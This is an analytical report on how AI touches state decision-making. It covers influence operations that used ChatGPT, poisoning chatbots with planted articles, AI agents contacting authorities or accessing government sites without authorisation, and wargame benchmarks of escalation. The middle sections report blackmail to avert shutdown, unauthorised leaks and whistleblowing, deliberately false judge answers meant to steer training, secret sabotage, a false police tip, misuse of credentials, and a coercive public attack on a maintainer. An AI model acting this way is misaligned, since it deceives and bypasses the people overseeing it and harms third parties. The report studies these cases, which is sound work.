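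- In Peru, the operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and instructed schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a wartime nationalist leader whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state, and many Poles associate his movement with massacres of Polish civilians. Some schools supposedly complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish media.
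- In Ecuador, they said a forged email had persuaded schools to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the private military company Blackwater. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom reports that OpenAI found matching stories in the Ecuadorian press, as well as a denial from the education ministry. The operators also spread a fake recording in which Ukraine's consul appeared to insult Ecuadorians.
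- In Bolivia, during anti-government protests in May, they spread a fake recording of an employee of the state water company. He seemed to warn that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water in La Paz. The government issued a denial.

Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026) reports that ChatGPT helped with some of the fake documents and audio scripts, and adapted the language to each country's institutions. This helps a forger in Russia who needs a fake letter from a Peruvian education office to sound authentic.

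OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, its first such rating, because politicians in several countries had commented publicly on its stories. A Polish member of the European Parliament, for example, responded to the story about the Peruvian schools. On Nimmo's scale, a politician who angrily denies a false story can still carry it to a new audience, so the rating does not mean that the politicians believed the stories.

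The rating could arguably have been higher, because Nimmo reserves Category 6 for a policy response or another concrete action, such as a school changing its timetable because of a forged letter. But the best evidence that the schools obeyed the letters is the operators' own account, which OpenAI had good reasons to distrust.

For some of their reports, the operators asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them, CNA reports. They have an incentive to do this because whoever pays for a covert campaign cannot easily check what it achieved, and the people running it want the money to continue.

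This makes it harder to confirm the claims from public sources. A news story that matches an operator's report may not support it, because the operator could have read the story first and then claimed credit for the event. A report written before the story appeared, or one containing details the story left out, would be much stronger evidence. The denials in Bolivia and Ecuador show that the false stories attracted official attention, but not who started each one.

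If the operators did invent successes, they also misled their own side. An official in Moscow who read their reports might conclude that Latin American opinion was turning against Ukraine and adjust policy accordingly. OpenAI did not name a Russian agency as the sponsor, but it noted that the operators asked about Politology, a successor to the network of the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology has reportedly come under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Lautman. The operators' questions about Politology do not prove that they worked for it.

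### Bogus Bylines

The second operation that OpenAI exposed that day, Bogus Bylines, originated in Iran and relied on the credibility of newspapers. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and offered their articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, to real editors. They used ChatGPT to revise English drafts to suit each publication and to write the accompanying emails. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

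One of the invented journalists was Ervin B. Hoskins, "an American freelance writer". Instagram's transparency information showed that his account was based in Iran.

One article reached the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida newspaper, through PeaceVoice, a syndication service the paper had used for years. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the publisher did not check the writer's identity because he trusted PeaceVoice. Each step made the article look more reliable, though nobody had verified it. A diplomat who monitors the foreign press would see an opinion piece in an American local paper, and an AI agent that summarises the press might count three reprints as three separate sources.

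The operators' identity remains uncertain. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* blames agents of the Iranian regime. But Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reports that OpenAI could not tell whether the operators had any link to the government, and thought they looked like a commercial firm running a campaign for hire. Internal reports appeared to exaggerate results through misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, which a firm would have reason to do if it wanted to keep its client.

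According to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, OpenAI rated the operation's articles Category 4 and the accompanying social media comments, which few people engaged with, Category 2. The operators used the same AI system to write about the same war in both cases, so the articles probably rated higher because of the editors, who already had readers.

Some of the difference also comes from the scale, on which a newspaper article counts as a breakout into the mainstream media even if hardly anyone reads it. None of these outlets was a major one.

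In June 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two operations of likely Chinese origin. One blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices in the United States, and the other attacked American tariffs. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reports that both relied on social media content and gained little or no genuine engagement.

Apparent access to the media can mislead investigators about a campaign's reach. In October 2024 OpenAI put a campaign called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it appeared to have "information partnerships". By August 2025 the campaign's main X account, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets, according to OpenAI (2025).

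Operators could have done all of this without AI. Nimmo describes Iranian operators inventing journalists to request interviews before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI considers Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines similar to sophisticated campaigns of that time. AI made the English more fluent and sped up the paperwork. This probably helps small operators most, since intelligence services could always afford good translators.

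### Campaigns run by AI agents

People still did most of the organising in all these operations, but in September 2026 American officials and security researchers described campaigns that left much more of it to AI agents. According to The Indian Express, Iran, China and groups in Israel had modified freely available Chinese models and used them to run hundreds of agents. With very little human involvement, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts.

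Investigators concluded that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns had state backing, and traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies. One of the companies, IntelEye, said it had been testing the safety of AI models and did not run influence campaigns.

The Iranian campaign came closest to officials. Its agents posed as ordinary residents of large American cities, posted popular memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts during the first half of the year.

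Tagging a politician in a comment sends them a notification, so their staff may see the comment and might take it for a constituent's view. If a senator's staff count messages for and against a war, fake ones could give the senator a false impression of public opinion, even if they persuade nobody. The office would need to verify that the writers are real voters, which is much easier with signed letters than with comments on X.

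These accounts of the campaigns come from officials and researchers who would not give their names and published no transcripts. A following of 80,000 shows some reach, but not how many followers were real or whether any politician noticed. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Dark Clark or VAGue Focus, where a company could read the operators' instructions.

That difference may persist. OpenAI caught the operators because they typed their plans into ChatGPT. People who run a modified model on their own computers leave no such record with an AI company. As more operators do this, we will learn less from published cases about what the most capable ones are doing.

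An earlier example became known only through a leak. Vinci writes that researchers at Vanderbilt University analysed the leaked documents, which came from the Chinese company GoLaxy and describe a system that builds psychological profiles of people from social media and then holds tailored conversations with them. According to Vinci, GoLaxy used the system in Hong Kong in 2020 and before Taiwan's election in 2024. The company denies building such profiles, deploying bots or doing election work.

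### Articles written for chatbots

Propagandists can also try to influence the AI tools that officials consult. A Russian network of websites known as Portal Kombat, or the Pravda network, published more than 3.6 million stories in dozens of languages in 2024, according to the monitoring company NewsGuard. Few people visit the sites. Vinci argues that the network's real target is AI models, which may repeat the stories to users who trust them.

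This could happen in two ways. A model may learn a false claim during training if the web pages its developer collected include the stories. Or a chatbot may search the web while answering a question, find one of the stories and use it as a source. The second way works fastest on obscure subjects. A search for a well-known battle will find thousands of reliable pages, but a rumour about a secret laboratory in a small Armenian town may appear only on the sites that invented it.

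AI now helps to produce this material as well as repeat it. In an operation OpenAI called Helgoland Bite, users in Russia had ChatGPT write German posts about Germany's 2025 election. They published the posts on a Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers, and a German-language site in the Pravda network regularly copied the channel's posts word for word. OpenAI placed the operation near the top of Category 2. That rating reflects a small human audience and does not measure how many AI systems later collected the text.

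Measurements of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. A few months later Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a smaller test of four chatbots in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, which found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site.

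The choice of questions explains at least part of the gap. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network was promoting, and some of its prompts were leading questions or came from a user who wanted to spread the claim. Alyukov and colleagues found that the chatbots mostly cited the network on narrow subjects where better sources were scarce. They concluded that this scarcity explained their results better than a successful effort to manipulate the models. Both tests date from 2025, and later models may perform differently.

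Neither figure is the chance that an official will see a planted claim, because most questions have nothing to do with one. Suppose an official asks a chatbot 20 questions a day, and one question in 1,000 touches on a subject where the network has planted something. At NewsGuard's rate, the official would get a planted claim about once every 150 working days. At the lower rate, it would be once every 1,000 working days, or roughly four years. But a ministry with 5,000 such officials would get between 5 and 33 planted claims a day. Most would do no harm, but the ministry would have no simple way of knowing which one had ended up in a brief.

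None of these investigations traced a planted article into a government's AI tool. Such an article could reach any tool that searches the open web, as Gemini does on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. A tool that searches only a classified archive is better protected, though such archives often include press reports.

CNN reported in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, that false AI-assisted intelligence nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear components. The incident suggests how much a false claim could matter. However, an AI system can make such an error without anyone planting a source, so this is not evidence that a campaign like Portal Kombat has succeeded.

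### Positions built into a model

A state can influence an AI tool more directly by regulating the company that makes it. Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Vinci reports that when Reporters Without Borders asked the Chinese model Qwen about the internment camps for Uyghurs, the model's answer described the camps as "education and vocational training centers" and questions about them as baseless speculation.

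In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. That November, Taiwan's National Security Bureau examined five Chinese AI apps and found that they favoured Beijing's positions, including on Taiwan's status.

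Both governments are rivals of China, and they chose the questions. A Chinese agency could write a test on which American models did badly. It would help if a country with less at stake repeated the test, but the basic finding is not surprising, since the Chinese companies are required by law to avoid certain answers.

If such a model made a Chinese company's bid for a port look slightly safer than it was, that would probably do a government more harm than a slogan about Xinjiang, which any diplomat would recognise. The published tests asked about well-known political subjects, so they give little evidence of whether models slant this kind of advice. Chinese models are also free to download and modify, which makes them attractive to poorer governments, and a ministry may not know which model its supplier built on.

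Vinci advises people to check one AI system against another. This should work fairly well against a position built into one country's models, but less well against a planted article, because two chatbots that search the same web may both find the article and appear to confirm each other.

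## Have AI systems approached authorities without being told to?

In the campaigns that OpenAI exposed, people chose the targets. An AI system might also contact an official or a public body without anyone asking it to, and developers have reported both experiments and real incidents in which something like this happened. Some were much more serious than others, so it helps to ask four questions about each one:

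- Did the AI system contact a state actor?
- Was the contact unauthorised, meaning that neither the developer nor the user had asked for it or allowed it?
- Was it deceptive, meaning that it could give the recipient a false belief about the facts or the sender?
- Did the system aim to change a decision?

A false message counts as deceptive here even if the system did not mean to mislead anyone, because an official who believes it will be misinformed either way. If an AI system set out to manipulate a government on its own initiative, the answer to all four questions would be yes.

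### Experiments in invented companies

In Anthropic's June 2025 study of 16 models, Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes the passage where Anthropic named this behaviour agentic misalignment, meaning that models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions".

In tests before its release in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 84% of the time, even when told that its replacement would have similar values, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. The Jerusalem Post reports that Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and other insider misconduct in up to 96% of tested scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals.

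Claude's threat to the executive was clearly meant to change a decision. Claude made the threat openly, so it was not deception, and the executive was not a state actor.

Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. Some of the good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, though 7% is still far below the rates of 2025.

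Another experiment with Opus 4 came closer to influencing a government. Anthropic placed the model in a fictional pharmaceutical company, where it found evidence that someone had manipulated clinical trial data. It wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and a newsroom, with detailed documentation. The Decoder says the prompts were vague, but Anthropic, in a passage quoted by BGR, called them "high-agency instructions", so the model had some encouragement to act boldly. The reports were not deceptive, since they matched the evidence the model had, and were presumably meant to get the regulators to investigate.

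Honest whistleblowing may be more likely than blackmail to affect what a government does, because regulators act on such reports. Anthropic warned that a model could get this wrong if it had incomplete or misleading information. A rival company could exploit this by planting a forged spreadsheet in a firm's shared folder. The firm's AI agent might find it and send the regulator a well-documented accusation from inside the accused company, without the rival ever contacting anyone. Innocent material could also lead to a false accusation. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* points out that an AI system may struggle to tell whether its user is planning a murder or writing a murder mystery.

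### Going through a colleague

Lynch and colleagues tested newer models in a scenario set in a fictional team at Anthropic, which was about to publish a safety claim that its new model could withstand a certain kind of attack with 150 examples. An older test had shown the model failing at 15. An AI assistant called Atlas could raise the problem internally, and the company's leaders told it they had looked into it and were confident in the result.

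The assistant sent confidential information outside the company without permission in nine of 260 runs (about 3.5%) with 13 models. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for three of the nine. In a separate run, an older version of xAI's Grok emailed internal test data to government contacts.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 at first accepted the leaders' decision. After the launch, the employee responsible for the test resigned and the old results disappeared from the shared drive. Claude then tried to email the company's outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It gave the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher, and told her that people at other companies were relying on the false claim. When she decided to act, Claude helped her write a post that would look like a routine question about methods.

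Atlas also warned Jenny that she could lose her job, and told her more than once that she did not have to do anything. She had asked to see the evidence herself, and the concern was legitimate, so it is hard to separate advice from steering in what Atlas did. If the post had gone to a regulator, it would have looked like a question from an employee, with no sign that an AI system had drafted it. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated way to count such runs, so they don't know how common the behavior is.

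The same study found that some models will give a false answer to change what happens next. The researchers asked AI systems to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was always "no". When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, it answered "yes" 74% of the time. When it was told that a "yes" would have that effect, it answered "yes" only 3% of the time.

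The researchers picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, such as refusing to help with mass surveillance. Models from other companies gave the wrong answer at most 14% of the time in the first condition, but they might do worse on subjects where their preferences are stronger.

No state actor was involved, but these answers were deceptive and often seemed intended to change a decision. If an agency asks a model whether an informant's report is credible and mentions that a yes would lead to an air strike, the model might call the report unreliable because it objects to the strike, without saying so. An agency could reduce this risk by not telling the model what the answer is for. In the experiment, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 19% when the researchers removed the sentence about the consequences.

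### A false witness in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test at Anthropic. In the test, the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One of the pages described the murder and had a form for public tips.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. The instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

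An AI model's false homicide tip went to spam, and no investigator saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic said that, judging by the transcript, Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, Claude's message asked the police to get in touch if the information was useful, but left the name and contact fields blank. This fits Anthropic's reading, because someone who wanted to mislead an investigation would probably have invented a witness the police could call.

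The White House called the incidents in Anthropic's report "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Fraud usually implies an intention to deceive, which nobody has shown here. The police made a narrower complaint, which is true whatever Claude intended. They objected that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a murder, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

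Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, and the department did not process them. It is unclear who confirmed this. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* attributes it to Anthropic, but UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* attributes it to the New York Times' anonymous sources. The second is more plausible, because Ghaffary says Anthropic's report did not name the agencies involved.

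The report describes two ways its models submitted forms by mistake. An unreleased model submitted a real government form when its practice copy failed to load or it accidentally closed the copy. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step but submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Either mistake could explain the visa applications without the system having tried to get anyone a visa.

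### Agents on government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in ways it had not intended. They accessed public information on two SEC sites and data from the Census Bureau. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that an agent accessed the Census data with login credentials it should not have used, but that the data was not sensitive. OpenAI said it had found no sign that its agents had entered SEC accounts or changed SEC data.

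In an independent investigation, Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office, but failed (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce also found suspicious activity on sites of other federal agencies and five states, though it could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI.

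Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described a similar incident. He said that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, without permission. OpenAI informed the government on 10 September and said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records, according to The Insider.

The agents in these cases were looking for information, not trying to influence anyone, though governments have good reasons to worry about agents entering their systems. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* says that the agents Transluce examined were often trying to answer ordinary research questions, and tried other methods when the usual ones failed. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, relaying the BBC, reports that in one case agents also published SEC data on another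 website, which OpenAI had not intended. That could matter if an agent altered the data and other people relied on the copy, but there is no report that this happened.

### When the obstacle is a person

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Training or testing can encourage this. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that cybersecurity evaluations, which developers run many thousands of times, create selection pressure towards persistence and creativity in getting past obstacles.

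An agent that treats a broken web page as an obstacle might treat an official the same way. Suppose a company tells an agent to get an export licence, and the licensing officer refuses because a certificate is missing. The agent should report the refusal to the company, but it could instead send the officer a made-up certificate, or write to the officer's superior in the name of the company's lawyer. Either would be an attempt to influence the state, even though the agent's only aim was to get the licence.

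Lynch and colleagues recount a related case in which an AI agent targeted a private citizen. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

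The maintainer's role was somewhat like an official's, because he decided what to accept. When he said no, the agent publicly pressured him. An official might be less vulnerable to such pressure, since a department can respond on the official's behalf and licensing decisions usually depend on written rules. But officials also have reputations to protect, and an agent could publish attacks on many of them with little extra effort.

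Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents also acted together outside their instructions when they attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

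### Contrived tests, real websites

The four questions show how differently the main cases compare.

| Case | State actor contacted? | Unauthorised? | Deceptive? | Aimed to change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail of an executive (experiment) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opus 4's reports to regulators (experiment) | Yes, fictionally | Partly | No | Apparently |
| False murder tip | Yes | Not expressly forbidden | Yes | Probably not |
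| Visa applications | Yes | Apparently | Unknown | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents on US and Australian sites | Only websites | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | No | Apparently | Unknown | Yes |

No case gets a clear yes to all four questions. The experiments come closest on motive, but a sceptic can reasonably say that researchers contrived them. An AI agent in a ministry, for example, will rarely find an order to shut it down and proof of an affair in the same inbox. Lynch and colleagues write that they deliberately searched for interesting failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models. The rates they report therefore measure how often a behaviour recurs in a scenario chosen partly because it produced that behaviour.

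The models may also have been acting out a role in what they took to be a test. In one of the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it remarked that the situation might be a test, and in four of the other eight. Those proportions are similar, though there were too few runs to rule out a real difference. In the case of Sonnet 4.5's blackmail, suspecting a test seems to have made the model behave better.

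Agents have now acted without authorisation on real websites that nobody designed to tempt them, which is the best reply to the sceptic. In June 2025, Anthropic said it knew of no agentic misalignment in real deployments. Just over a year later, one of Anthropic's models had sent a false witness statement to a real police department.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside organisation's computer during a cybersecurity exercise that had accidentally given it internet access. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model seemed to think the computer was part of the exercise, and considered that it might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning. It is therefore not very reassuring if a model misbehaves only when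 it thinks nothing is real, because it could write to a real minister while believing that he is a character in an exercise.

But the real incidents do not confirm what the experiments seemed to show. Most occurred during training or testing that used the live internet, and none involved a system with an apparent reason to want something from a government. In the blackmail experiment, Claude had a motive and a person to threaten, whereas Haiku 4.5 only had a form to fill in. The Haiku 4.5 incident could be an ordinary software error that produced unusually fluent text, though someone who already fears misaligned AI may see both cases as signs of the same danger.

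*Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a model's explanations of its actions are not a reliable guide to its motives, so reading them will not settle this. Repeating the situation with changes would tell us more. If Haiku 4.5 invented equally confident messages on pages about lost cats and restaurant bookings, the murder tip would look like careless form-filling. If it invented them mainly where they could affect an investigation, Anthropic would have to reconsider its explanation.

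It is also hard to know how many cases have gone unnoticed. Anthropic took more than two months to find the tip in its own records, and the police did not know about it until the company told them. A more convincing message, sent by a customer's agent, might never be discovered. However, the developers are now searching their records and disclosing cases as minor as the copying of public data. They would probably have disclosed an attempt to influence a minister if they had found one, particularly since the White House now requires them to notify whoever is affected.

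Enough mistakes could influence a government even without any aim behind them. Suppose an automated test visits a million web pages, and one visit in 10,000 ends with an invented comment to a public body. That makes 100 false comments, which would do little harm spread across 100 agencies. But the visa applications suggest that a test can return to the same form many times. If all 100 comments went to one town's consultation on a new road, they could easily outnumber the residents' replies. Because nobody would be running a campaign, the council would have no reason to suspect one.

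## Which way do AI systems lean in foreign-policy crises?

An AI system can influence a government just by answering an official's question. If a minister asks whether to send troops to the border, the answer will reflect the model's lean as well as the facts. Even an unintended lean matters, particularly if officials defer to AI advice as readily as the analysts in the Anthropic trial did. Most of the public evidence about such leans comes from crises researchers invented.

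In a simulated crisis, researchers write a scenario, tell the model which country it leads or advises, and give it a menu of actions, which might range from opening peace talks to launching nuclear weapons. After the model chooses, a program works out the consequences, and the model reads them before choosing again. Each action has a score for how much it escalates the conflict, so researchers can compare models by their average scores. Some tests instead ask a single multiple-choice question, which makes them practical to repeat thousands of times.

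### Eight countries, one model

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight invented countries interacting for 14 days. In each game, the same model controlled all eight. Each day a country could take up to three of 27 actions and send any number of messages. Some games began in peace, some with an invasion and some with a cyberattack. The researchers did not tell the models that they were in a simulation.

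The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on people's ratings to make it more helpful and less harmful. They ran each simulation ten times, according to Elbaum and Panter, who later rebuilt the wargame. All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated even in games that began in peace. The models tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most, which suggests that training on people's ratings restrains a model somewhat.

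One model played every country, so a slightly aggressive model faced seven copies of itself, and each copy could provoke the others. The scores therefore measure how a group of identical models behaves, which may be more aggressive than the advice one model would give a single government.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose what it actually did. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident made a move harsher than the model had intended, and only that model knew it was an accident.

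Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated moves that were already extreme. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none did, even when losing badly. An AI adviser with the same lean might never suggest a concession to a real official, who might not notice that the option was missing.

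Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior sharply. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The samples are small, and Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change. But a company that tested the model only without deadlines could easily have concluded that it was too cautious to be dangerous.

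The set-up probably encouraged some of this aggression. Every game ended with a winner, so a compromise that kept both countries safe could still count as a loss. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable. When Gemini wrote that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait", it may simply have been following the role it was given.

### The country that asks

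A model may give different advice to different countries. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, varying the countries involved to make 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

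Several of the same researchers tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They again varied the countries involved, and they asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could choose no escalation, conventional threats or force, or nuclear threats or force. The share of nuclear choices ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time.

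On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations, although it had received some of the most forceful advice in the 2025 benchmark. Both results could be right, since a model might readily advise Washington to use conventional force but not nuclear weapons. The models and questions had both changed, though, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from each.

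Giving different advice to different countries is not necessarily biased. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser would take that into account. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The lean could still mislead American analysts who asked a model what North Korea was likely to do next. A model that readily recommends nuclear threats when advising North Korea might also predict that the country will make them, although the benchmark did not test predictions.

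The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once, and DeepSeek did so for 42%. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and five staff officers each ask it once, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵). An officer who already wants a tougher line can also keep asking until the model recommends one.

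Both benchmarks come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Scale AI was working on military decision systems for the US government, according to Rivera and colleagues, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such systems. But it has published the scenarios and answers from the 2026 benchmark, which lets others check them.

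### Fifty words of instructions

An agency may be able to change a model's lean quite easily. Elbaum and Panter reran the peaceful version of the 2024 wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model they chose partly because it had little safety training. They scored actions from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran each version of the game ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score per country |
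|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
| The model first writes a plan that balances its aims and the risks | 4.61 |
| Almost no randomness in the model's choice of words | 3.33 |
| The model first writes down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 |

The extra instructions added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Asking for ways to de-escalate also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times in the ten original games. A summary of research on escalation lowered the average score by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

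That goes further than ten runs of one small model can support. The score also does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a government that gave in to every threat could score very well. If 50 words can cut escalation by more than half, someone with access to the instructions could probably write 50 others that increase it.

Wording had a smaller effect in the nuclear benchmark. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models.

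The language of the instructions can matter much more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models played adviser to a country in the last round of a game. Only that country had nuclear weapons. A launch would win the game, and the other side could not retaliate. The prompt included the expectation of the country's leaders that they would win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each combination of model, situation and language 30 times.

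Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese when its country was already winning easily, and in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese when the two sides were level. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning. Five other models launched in most runs in every language, and four of those almost always did.

When Touchent then told Claude, in English, to do all its reasoning in English, its launch rate while winning rose from 40% to 93%. When the instruction, still in English, was to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons carries stronger associations with human suffering, and Claude did use more moral language in Japanese. But the models hardly ever referred directly to Japan's history with nuclear weapons. The Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared once in 8,646 explanations.

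If this carries over to real advice, the Japanese and US governments could ask the same model about the same crisis and get different recommendations. Each might then mistake the other's position for a considered political choice.

### The same crisis with human players

Escalation scores mean little unless we know what people would do in the same situation. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities who had played four simulations in their courses. Three were about international tensions in the Middle East, around Taiwan and in the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. In each round, each group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models got the same reading material and menus.

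In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% (Grok 4.1) and 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Picking at random from menus of three to six options would produce agreement of about 17–33%, so the models did hardly better than chance. This may be partly because the prompt required each model to make both rounds of decisions at once, whereas the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before making their second choices.

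The students also chose harsher actions in the second round, so rising severity is not unique to AI. The models' explanations stayed conciliatory even as their choices became harsher. In about a third of cases, the main stated reason was to keep the situation stable or to de-escalate. An official who read only the explanation might underestimate how harsh the advice was.

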